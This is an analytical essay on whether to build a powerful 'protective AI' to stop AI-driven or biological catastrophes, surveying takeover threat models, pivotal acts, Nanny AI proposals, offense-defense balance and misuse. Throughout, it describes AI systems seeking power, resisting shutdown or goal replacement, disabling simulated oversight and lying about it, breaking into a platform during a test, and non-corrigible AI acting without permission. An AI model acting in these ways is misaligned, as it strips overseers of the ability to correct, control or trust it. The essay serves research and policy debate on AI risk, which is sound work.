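# Needing a powerful AI to prevent catastrophe when the AI is itself a danger: is there a third path?

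## The dilemma and the three claims it rests on

A protective AI is a powerful AI that someone builds or uses to stop catastrophes that other people's AI, or a dangerous technology such as an engineered virus, would otherwise cause. Whether anyone should build one is an open problem in the study of AI risk, and both options look bad. If nobody builds one, other people may use very capable AI to do enormous harm, or may lose control of it. If somebody builds one, that AI or the people who command it may cause a catastrophe. A third path would avoid both outcomes.

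Suppose a laboratory has an AI that is better than any human expert at biology and computer security. Its staff have good reason to think the system could recognise an engineered pandemic from the first few hospital samples and design a vaccine within days. They think it could also find and shut down another group's runaway AI that was copying itself from server to server. But they cannot show that their own system is safe. It has behaved well in every test, but this is weak evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that developers cannot give solid, quantified assurances against harmful behaviour. *The Problem*, a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a test in which an AI has no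 real chance to take over reveals little about what it would do if it had one. Meanwhile, three other groups are about a year behind, and one of them is careless. The laboratory's director can either use the system or leave it off and hope that no catastrophe happens.

### Terms

The laboratory's system is an agent, an AI that chooses and takes actions to reach goals rather than only answering questions. It may or may not be a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

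Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause great harm or to seize power. Misalignment is an AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had meant to teach it to fetch the coin but had taught it to go to a location, and both goals produced the same behaviour as long as the coin didn't move.

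The offence-defence balance is the cost of an attack relative to the cost of preventing or absorbing it. If a small group could make a virus for the price of a car, and stopping it took a worldwide vaccination campaign, the balance would heavily favour attack.

### The three claims

The director's predicament rests on three claims:

1. The spread claim: unless something stops them, some actors will obtain AI able to cause catastrophe.
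2. The need claim: only an AI of comparable power can stop them.
3. The danger claim: an AI of that power is itself likely enough to cause catastrophe that building it is unacceptable.

Suppose all three claims are true. If the director leaves the system off, some of the other groups will end up with AI able to cause catastrophe (the spread claim), and nothing else will stop them (the need claim). Turning the system on is also unacceptable (the danger claim). The director must do one or the other, so the director has no acceptable choice.

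This reasoning has a gap, because an actor able to cause a catastrophe may never do so. But a catastrophe becomes more likely with more such actors and more time, which closes most of the gap. Imagine twenty groups with such an AI, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per year of misusing it or losing control. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, in the first year and about 87 per cent over ten years. The figures are invented, and real groups would not be independent, but the world's risk would still be well above that of any single careful group. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the same point by arguing that even groups that try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone.

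One choice can be worse than the other even if neither is acceptable. A director who put the risk of catastrophe at 60 per cent with the system off and 30 per cent with it on would have a reason to turn it on, but would still be accepting a risk that no responsible regulator would allow in any other industry.

The spread claim rests mostly on the difficulty of stopping everybody. MIRI point out that when a cautious project halts, it does nothing to restrain the incautious ones. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at AI with general human-level abilities, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would undermine any agreement that works by controlling chips. Open-weight models, whose parameters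 anyone can download, run and modify, make the problem worse because nobody can recall a copy. Yoshua Bengio observed in *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) that even if people knew how to build a safe superintelligence, it is unclear how they would prevent others from building a rogue one.

An earlier, broader form of the need claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that some future technology may let small groups wreck civilisation unless states gain extraordinary powers of prevention. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives two reasons to doubt ordinary defences. Some technologies may favour attack so strongly that no feasible defence exists. Even where defence would eventually win, attackers may have time to act first. For example, people might eventually harden every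 critical computer system, but AI able to attack those systems could arrive before they finish.

These reasons suggest that weaker defences will fail, but they do not show that a powerful AI would succeed, which a builder of protective AI also needs to show. If attack really is that much easier than defence, a defender would lose to an attacker with an equally powerful AI. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers aligned defensive AI against hostile AI of the same class and concludes that the balance remains uncertain. So the director's system might be both dangerous and of little use.

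### Why an AI with the wrong aims might seek power

The danger claim covers misuse as well as misalignment, but the most common argument for it concerns misalignment. Carlsmith (2021) gives a standard version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, arguing that agents much more intelligent than humans and with the wrong objectives would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over humans, meaning that power would help them achieve those objectives.

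The argument is that an agent able to finish long, difficult tasks has to keep steering towards its goal when circumstances change. MIRI compare such an agent to Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks it but always plays to win. If a very capable agent acted in the world with the same persistence, but towards a goal its makers did not intend, people who obstructed that goal would be obstacles. So would attempts to replace the goal or switch the agent off, because either would stop it from achieving the original goal. Money, computers and influence would be useful to it, because they help with almost any goal. The argument does not require the machine to feel hatred or fear, or to be conscious. Here, saying that an AI has a goal means only that it persistently acts in ways that bring about a particular result.

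Some philosophers doubt that the incentive is so strong. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) answer the two objections they consider best. In one, Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an AI has reason to seek extreme power only if it would serve the AI's goal better than moderate power, which it often won't. Overpowering humanity has drawbacks, and a specialised method may reach the goal more directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a sufficiently superior AI, and that more resources keep helping with open-ended goals ("maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight"). They also say an agent can use the direct method and gather power as well, much as people drink water and also look after their general health.

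The other objection is that training may produce competing habits, each triggered by its own context, with no single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is too useful for highly capable AI to lack it, and that an AI able to plan would recognize that power is useful. Even an AI with only habits could have a habit of grabbing resources, since training selects habits for their usefulness.

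The argument depends heavily on the reply about costs, which holds only for an AI strong enough to overpower humanity easily. The laboratory's system might be able to stop a pandemic without being nearly that strong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible given current research, and think that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a further doubt, arguing that misalignment and a vast gap in strength between AI and humans do not by themselves guarantee catastrophe. It examines a series of cases in which humans grow steadily weaker: first they can punish the AI, then they cannot but rival AIs compete for what humans produce, then there are no rivals, and finally the AI has no long-term stake in humanity. At least part of this argument depends on the AI having some use for human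 output. MIRI think that use would not last, and compare it to horses' labour, which people stopped needing once they had cars.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and nobody has a way to measure that probability. MIRI's research leaders put it above 90 per cent if governments do not intervene forcefully. Bengio and colleagues report that other experts find such outcomes implausible, either because they think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

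### Where AI stood in December 2026

By December 2026 no AI far exceeded the best humans at almost all intellectual work, but the director's problem was no longer distant. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By the end of the year, the most capable AI models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents had also come to play a crucial role in engineering AI itself. Several companies had added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. AIs had also misbehaved outside the laboratory. Rendall and colleagues say that AIs already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and they cite investigations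 of an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Where a third path could lie

Any third path must make at least one of the three claims false, because the director has no way out if all three hold. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) uses the same method to ask how humanity might survive AI. It starts with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and sorts the ways humanity might survive by which premise fails. AI might never become that powerful, because the science proves too hard or because humanity bans the research. Or it might become that powerful without destroying humanity, because its goals keep it from doing so or because people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

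Their scheme has nothing that corresponds to the need claim, because they don't ask whether anyone should build an AI for protection. Adding that claim gives three groups of third paths.

Preventing people from building the dangerous AI would make the spread claim false. MIRI favour this and call for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with tight control over the hardware, until people know how to align it. A milder option is pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safeguards can keep up. According to Cappelen and colleagues, the main difficulty with a ban is that it needs the whole world's agreement, and every party has something to gain by continuing development. A scientific dead end would also make the spread claim false, but nobody can choose that.

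The need claim would be false if weaker defenses were enough. The director could then leave the system off and rely on vaccine stockpiles, hardened software, police work and less capable AI.

The remaining family is powerful AI that is not dangerous, which would make the danger claim false. It could be an AI with reliably good aims, an AI under very strong supervision, or a design that makes predictions and takes no actions. Any of these must also deal with misuse because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung stress, an AI that faithfully obeys its operators also obeys operators who want to seize power.

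Some proposals belong to more than one family. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems falsifies the need claim if weaker tools can do it, and bears on the danger claim if the system being monitored is the protective AI itself. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the scheme of Cappelen and colleagues fits some futures badly, particularly those with many superhuman AIs, many of them misaligned. If such AIs held one another in check, the director's system could be misaligned and still cause no catastrophe, which would count against the danger claim for reasons that have little to do with the system's design. Proposals can also work in sequence. A thirty-year ban that held would keep the spread claim from being true during that time, while researchers tried to make the danger claim false.

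Some apparent ways out of the dilemma still require taking the risk they were meant to avoid. Suppose the director used the system to carry out a pivotal act, a single decisive action that prevents anyone from building a catastrophic AI afterwards. The spread claim would then be false, but only because someone had already built and used a dangerous AI.

### Why this is not a choice between fast and slow

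The dilemma is separate from the question of how quickly to develop AI, though people often confuse the two. A laboratory that spends twenty years carefully developing its system may still have to decide whether to use it without proof that it is safe. If every group in the world slows down by the same amount and does nothing else, the same groups will build the same AI later. Many people also want faster development for commercial or scientific reasons unrelated to preventing catastrophe.

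The speed of AI development matters to the dilemma because it affects whether the claims hold. Extra time helps if people spend it on alignment or defences. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race towards superintelligence would take time and resources away from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

Rendall and colleagues also examine the best-known argument for racing, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then, if necessary, use part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would not launch a preventive war and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Even if all of that went well, the plan would settle only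 who holds the powerful AI, and the danger claim would still hold until the safety work succeeded.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the claims

The useful evidence on the spread claim is largely historical and political: how well states have held back dangerous technologies, how many groups are trying to build very capable AI, what the hardware costs, and whether inspectors could verify a limit. History is an imperfect guide because a finished AI model, unlike a nuclear weapon, is a file that people can copy.

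Researchers can test the need claim more directly by pitting attackers and defenders with AI of different strengths against each other, and by looking at what happened when defenders received a powerful system before anyone else. But a defence has to work against every catastrophic attack, including those nobody has thought of. The draft treaty describes it as overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against, and no finite number of tests in which the defence succeeds could refute that.

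Evidence on the danger claim includes the philosophical argument about power, mathematical proofs about particular designs, laboratory tests and the behaviour of systems in use. A proof applies to a real system only as far as its assumptions match that system. In laboratory tests, AI models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, though Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that such behaviour was rudimentary and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Formal models can combine estimates for all three claims and show which ones most affect the decision, but they don't produce the estimates themselves.

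Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The problem is more acute for the laboratory's director, because the most direct evidence about how the system behaves with real power would come from giving it real power.

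## The argument that only a powerful AI could stop another

The director would have no reason to take that gamble if something weaker could prevent the catastrophe. The need claim is that nothing weaker could. The best-known argument for it was originally about dangerous inventions in general.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

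Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep the discovery secret without telling them what it was. If nuclear physics had been banned, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed people on the spot for keeping the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build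 a bomb.

Few people would want to blow up a city, but he thinks it plausible that more than one in a million would do it whatever the penalty. With eight billion people alive, that is more than 8,000, and a few hundred might be enough.

The hypothesis itself says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

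- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

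Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. That death toll, as a share of population, is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants it to mark the point at which people who dislike surveillance or world government might reasonably accept them.

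Another kind of black ball, besides cheap weapons, is a technology that gives a few powerful actors a strong incentive to do something terrible. Nuclear weapons would have done this if whoever struck first could have escaped retaliation. He puts a race to build superintelligence in this category. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

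He considers four general remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He rejects a halt to all invention as a catastrophe in its own right, but favours delaying dangerous technologies and hurrying protective ones. Changing motives would do little against cheap weapons. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows even roughly how many destroyers it would take. A simple calculation gives a figure in that range. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across four orders of magnitude, on a logarithmic scale, then halving the number of would-be destroyers changes the outcome in about 7.5 per cent of cases (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4).

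That leaves policing and governance. As an extreme example of policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI software screens the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would have to stop states as well as individuals. It could come from international institutions, or from one superpower dominant enough to impose its will on everyone else. He argues that policing and governance would both need to be in place beforehand, since there might be only hours or days of warning.

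He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also doesn't say whether surveillance on this scale would be worth its dangers.

### Objections to the hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says he has not seen anyone chart such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear bombs and AK-47 rifles scored about the same per dollar on an index of lethality. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that someone who steals a bomb doesn't pay what it cost to build. Hanson's argument is a good reply to the claim that the danger is already rising, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, whose hypothesis concerns a technology that may not exist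 yet and may lack the barriers that made earlier weapons expensive.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. Anyone who counts the unlikely disasters that more government would prevent should also count the unlikely ones it would cause. Bostrom openly leaves out the second kind, so his paper gives a reason for surveillance but doesn't show that anyone should build it.

The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts for the sake of argument that black balls exist but denies that surveillance is the only defense. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment might defeat an engineered virus. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, the essay argues, faster progress is safer, because doubling the speed of all invention would cut a ten-year gap between a weapon and its antidote to five years. The arithmetic is right, but vaccination campaigns would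 not run twice as fast just because laboratories did, and a weapon that kills within weeks would do its damage in either gap. The essay supports its optimism about antidotes with a guess that at most about one technology in 500 million is a black ball. That rarity would not guarantee an antidote to one that was invented.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, proposes a map of possible technologies and the links between them, so that people could see where the dangerous ones lie and avoid them. Ćirković also points out that totalitarian rule radicalises people, so a badly run surveillance state might enlarge the apocalyptic residual it watches. He offers both ideas as additions to Bostrom's remedies. The map might help with some future weapon, but knowing about a danger protects people only if they act on that knowledge. Many researchers foresaw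 the danger from AI, and AI development continued.

### Giving the job to an AI

Bostrom's monitoring stations have human staff. If an AI did the monitoring and also made the decisions, the result would be a singleton, his earlier term for a world order with one decision-making authority at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world government or a dictatorship would also be a singleton, but a superintelligence might be able to create one without asking anyone.

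The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed deliberately building something similar. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes an AI perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, which would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a massive robot force. It would prevent technologies that threatened its mission. Its built-in goals would discourage it from rapidly increasing its own intelligence or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI, and people would spend that time learning how to create such an AI safely. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) also considers a version that would hold off superintelligence forever.

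Goertzel argues from five premises. Four are that nobody can halt technological progress in practice, that destruction keeps getting easier, that people are losing the ability to monitor these developments, and that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that reliably produced a good future. The other premise, which he labels a value judgement, is that permanent limits on technology are undesirable.

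The argument depends mostly on its premise about how easy a Nanny AI would be to build. According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. The list of goals partly supports this. An AI that must avoid whatever most people would oppose has to understand people extremely well. It would also need some way to decide what to do if most people opposed its blocking of a popular but dangerous technology. As a safeguard, Goertzel adds the goal of staying open to the suggestion that the AI has misread its goals, though he admits that it might misread this goal too.

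He also argues that an AI with no serious rivals would have no need to compete for power. But the reasons Carlsmith and others give for why an AI might seek power don't depend on rivals, and a Nanny would control the world's robots from the start. Ultimately, he defends the Nanny as risky but better than the alternatives.

### The claim that nothing weak would work

A pivotal act is a more modest idea than a 200-year guardianship, since the AI would have to do only one thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in 2022 that even this would take a dangerously powerful AI. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of his list of reasons to expect disaster, calls it a "pivotal use". His reasoning goes like this:

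1. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading group is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to.
2. A weak, safe AI does not stop those groups. A sponge is safe too, he remarks, and it stops nobody.
3. So the leading group must use its AI for some act large enough to stop them all.
4. People cannot perform such an act unaided, because the groups they would have to stop are roughly as capable as they are. The AI must do things that its makers could not work out for themselves.
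5. An AI able to do such things could also kill everyone, so its weakness cannot be what makes it safe.

Yudkowsky's usual example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. He says he wouldn't do this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required. He concludes that no act is weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work, yet beyond what people can do today without AI.

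Yudkowsky concludes that any AI powerful enough to help defenders stop every dangerous AI would also be powerful enough to do great harm if its aims were wrong.

He gives no calculation for his estimated timetable. He says the deadline would go away if progress in both hardware and software came to a severe halt worldwide, so the argument assumes that no treaty will bring about such a halt.

A weak AI sitting on a server stops nobody, but many weak measures might succeed together where each would fail alone, just as many separate precautions make flying safe. Engineers made flying safe by studying crashes, however, and Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure with AI to leave nobody alive to study it. The post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives a reason for more hope, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's point that an AI whose developer will replace it within months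 may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of winning. If so, the first rebellions might come from AIs too weak to succeed, and people would get some practice at stopping them.

The claim that people could not act without a powerful AI confuses inability with unwillingness. The forum discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* considers a proposal that would need no AI at all. One participant thought the ten years gained would count as pivotal to anyone expecting disaster within two, while another doubted that the world would be better off afterwards. Governments have the weapons to do it but refrain because it would be monstrous. They could also agree to stop making advanced chips, which would be far better, but they lack the will. A fairly weak AI might therefore be enough if it supplied evidence that changed governments' minds. Yudkowsky dismisses the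 idea of improving public debate with a chatbot as far too feeble to stop a determined developer. His objection is a prediction about politics, though it may be right.

Whether an AI with the needed ability would also be dangerous depends on how closely different skills go together. Yudkowsky argues against expecting an AI to be brilliant at a single kind of engineering but poor at hacking or manipulation, comparing this to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which he says nobody can build. The comparison is less convincing for designing proteins and deceiving people, which have much less in common than driving cars of different colors.

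Even if the step holds, an AI able to kill everyone would not necessarily do so. Yudkowsky compares a pivotal AI to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents it, but engineers do run nuclear cores. His five steps can prove at most that a protective AI would have to be safe by design. To show that it would be a danger, he needs separate arguments that nobody is on course to produce such a design. His main one is that developers cannot let an AI practise burning all GPUs a thousand times, so its good behaviour would have to carry over from safe training to a dangerous situation it had never met. He thinks people could solve this problem given a century and unlimited retries.

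He also relies on the fact that people have searched for a weak pivotal act that would work, and nobody has yet named one. But he says that every known pivotal act is politically unmentionable, and he uses the GPU example partly because he can disown it. Other people can't easily judge the search, because its best results stay private.

### One group's act or many groups' work

Someone can accept that no weak act exists and still oppose planning a strong one. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch criticises an inference he had heard from dozens of people. They reason that badly aligned AI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build safe AI lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably do so. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to destroy everybody else's hardware.

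Critch accepts the premises, except that he would say "the world" lets the others continue. He rejects the conclusion because he thinks the group need not do everything itself. It would probably develop other surprising capabilities well before it had such an AI, and it could show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders could then help with regulation.

Critch also argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to sabotage its competitors has to hire people willing to do that, and they may come to distrust one another. Staff who leave reveal the plan. Competitors then fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. When the AI is ready, its owners feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Critch does want people to develop ways of disabling hardware in an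 emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan this.

A reader objected that supporters of pivotal acts mostly know these drawbacks but don't expect the United Nations, or anyone else, to listen. If that is the real disagreement, it is about how institutions respond to evidence, and neither side can settle it by reasoning about AI.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch quotes Yudkowsky's passage on weak acts and agrees with it, taking it as a reason why no single company, state or AI should try to rescue the world alone. He instead proposes a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters while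 various states installed them, so the world would change piece by piece and nobody would have cause to fear a coup.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. One reader, an engineer, argued that people can already build simple, redundant systems that are effectively impossible to hack. Another thought that software that hunts for rogue AI would be hackable, because it would have to take in huge amounts of data and receive constant updates. The engineer also suspected that a pulse emitter would amount to a missile, so a false alarm about a computer in Russia or China could mean firing on a nuclear power.

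These objections to the immune system are serious, but they leave out one advantage of sharing the work. Yudkowsky's argument depends on opponents being about as capable as the people trying to stop them. Every state or company that joins the process is one fewer opponent, and the rest have less money and fewer chips. Cooperation therefore lowers *d*, perhaps by a lot.

Some people who once put their hopes in pivotal acts have also moved towards cooperation, and now prefer treaties that ban dangerous AI. At least some of them changed their minds because they no longer expect anyone to align a powerful AI well enough, or soon enough, to trust it with such an act.

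### Whether the defenders could stay ahead

Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, disputes the idea that AIs built later would remain a threat. He argues that if the first powerful AIs are aligned well enough to do research and run industry and security forces, they could reach the limits of technology and build an enormous industrial base, partly from unclaimed resources in space. An AI built later would have too few resources to compete, even if it were just as clever. The defenders could block engineered viruses with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation. They could also find software flaws before poorer attackers did and meet each nuclear missile with many interceptors.

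The remaining danger would be a technology so destructive that a tiny group could use it to wreck a vastly richer civilisation. Shulman argues that the larger civilisation would discover such a technology first because it would do far more research. It could then negotiate a ban, or enforce one safely if negotiations failed. This in effect answers the easy-nukes case, in which Szilard's discovery was so dangerous because the world had no head start on it.

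The argument works only if the first powerful AIs are aligned. Shulman recognises this, and thinks people see a need for a ban after that point almost entirely because they expect alignment to fail. His argument therefore doesn't answer the claim that the AI is itself a danger. The transition would also be dangerous. Explosive industrial growth might let one country disarm its rivals, who would see this coming, and Shulman concedes that if the rivals could not reach a deal, every option would look frightening. The leader might also lose its lead. A reader who had defended a similar view under Critch's first post noted that caution takes a project extra time and money, so a careless project may overtake a careful one.

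Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took a middle position in his 2022 essay "Racing through a minefield". He compared AI development to a race in which one runner's misstep could harm everyone. He proposed that cautious developers combine several measures rather than rely on a single decisive act. They would work on alignment, warn others about dangers, guard their models against theft, help monitor reckless projects, and use AI for defence as soon as it was safe enough. Each measure reduces how powerful the protective AI must be, so the need for a powerful AI becomes a matter of degree.

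But several modest AIs may not be safer than one strong one. Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still overpower people if they outnumbered them and worked together. If so, *s* depends on how many copies are running as well as how clever each one is, and a defence of millions of ordinary AIs could exceed *s*.

Byrnes (2022) is much more pessimistic than Shulman. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, he expects good AIs to fail against bad ones in many situations, even when the good ones are powerful. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust a good AI enough to let it act. In a passage from his series on brain-like AI, which Max Ra quotes, he adds that a runaway AI can steal, lie and start wars or pandemics, and does not have to coordinate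 humans with different aims. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an AI acting for a company or government would also have to obey the law, which might forbid it to break into the computers where a hostile AI was running. Legislators could authorise defenders to do this in advance, but the hostile AI would still have the advantage of being willing to start a pandemic.

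Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The options he considers more feasible are all extreme. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building such AI, build a massive defence system, or rely on friendly AIs that are not corrigible, meaning they would not let people correct them or switch them off. Such an AI could act without waiting for permission from people who distrusted it. But nobody could fix its aims if its makers had got them slightly wrong.

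Byrnes and Shulman differ largely because they are considering different times. Byrnes is concerned with an attack on something like the present world, with its nuclear arsenals and insecure computers. Shulman describes a civilisation that has already benefited from aligned AI for some time. Both could be right, in which case the danger lies in the period between, and the length of that period matters more than the balance at its end.

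### What argument alone can settle

Logic only partly supports the claim that a powerful AI is needed. If *d* is greater than *s*, a protective AI cannot be safe merely by being weak, so anyone who wants protection must either make a powerful AI safe or lower *d*. Logic can also show that some inferences are bad, such as the one from "somebody must stop the others" to "the first laboratory must do it by force".

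The argument cannot determine the values of *s* and *d*, which change as the world does. Competitors' progress raises *d*, because defenders have more to stop. Hardened software, vaccine stockpiles and agreements among governments lower it. Nearly all the disputed premises are therefore empirical, including how quickly followers catch up with a leader, whether skill at engineering brings skill at manipulation, and how much easier attack is than defence.

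How governments would respond to a clear warning is harder to test than any of these, and both Critch's process and the treaties depend on it. Bostrom finds the nuclear precedent discouraging. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that an accident or a crisis could annihilate them, but after decades of effort they agreed on only limited disarmament.

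## Who would command a protective AI, and what they could do with it

Even if the laboratory's director somehow got the missing proof, and the system did whatever its operators wanted, the risk of misuse would remain. An AI able to shut down every hostile AI in the world could probably also defeat a rival army or silence a free press. Somebody would have to give it orders, and everyone else would depend on that person's restraint.

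Rulers' power has always been limited by their need for other people to carry out their orders. Research on coups suggests that before military units comply, they look for signs of who is in control and whom others will support. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how civilians might lose control of AI used by the state, draws on this research and on work showing that rulers both need and fear their armed forces. A ruler whose army consisted of obedient software would have much less to fear. The need for people has also limited surveillance. The think tank CEPA points out that an intelligence agency has to choose whom to watch because it has only so many linguists and analysts. AI could do their work across a whole population.

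Power gained in this way might also last. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), regimes struggle to keep their supporters loyal, and AI with permanent values could solve that problem. But the same surveillance could help catch bioterrorists or people plotting a coup. A government seeking protection might buy the same system as one seeking to repress its people.

### The two horns of the dilemma

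Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma: an AI far superior to humans may take over if it has the wrong aims, and its makers may use it to take over if it has the aims they intended. The second half comes largely from the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AI "by definition, tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Friederich also thinks the danger of misalignment mostly passes once people know how to build aligned AI and do so, while an obedient AI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because good operators can become corrupt or be replaced by worse ones.

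Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer the objections to the first horn about the drawbacks of power and about AI with only habits. They also give a reason to worry that doesn't depend on any theory of power-seeking. If superintelligent extraterrestrials able to enslave or destroy humanity were on their way to Earth, people would have good reason to worry even if every argument about the visitors' intentions were flawed. The analogy shows that creating a superintelligent AI without understanding it would be reckless, though not how likely a takeover would be. They accept part of the objections, granting that a misaligned AI might be less likely to seize power if its goals are limited or it doesn't pursue any goal consistently.

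Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more critical of the reasoning behind the second horn. Friederich's argument doesn't follow from the meaning of "aligned" alone, because it also assumes that the operators are a small group. If an AI served the aims of every being whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders for it to harm on the group's behalf, so alignment doesn't logically imply misuse. They conclude that whether alignment work increases the risk of misuse is "a contingent empirical question", and that several of today's methods plausibly do increase it.

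### Whose aims, how closely and for how long

If the conflict is only a tradeoff, some designs may do better than others on both risks. A country could build a defence AI to detect engineered viruses, repel cyberattacks and disable hostile AI.

The builders of a protective AI have to decide whose aims it will serve. If it serves the president, the president can order it to jam the opposition's phones. If it serves the country's citizens, it should refuse that order, but it might still wreck a neighbour's power grid to make those citizens slightly safer. Only an AI that served everyone would protect the neighbours too. But people's aims conflict, and Sekatskaya notes in *Against Coercion* (2026) that even moral philosophers and legal scholars have not agreed on a list of values to give an AI. Whoever chose how to weigh everyone's aims would therefore hold a lot of power.

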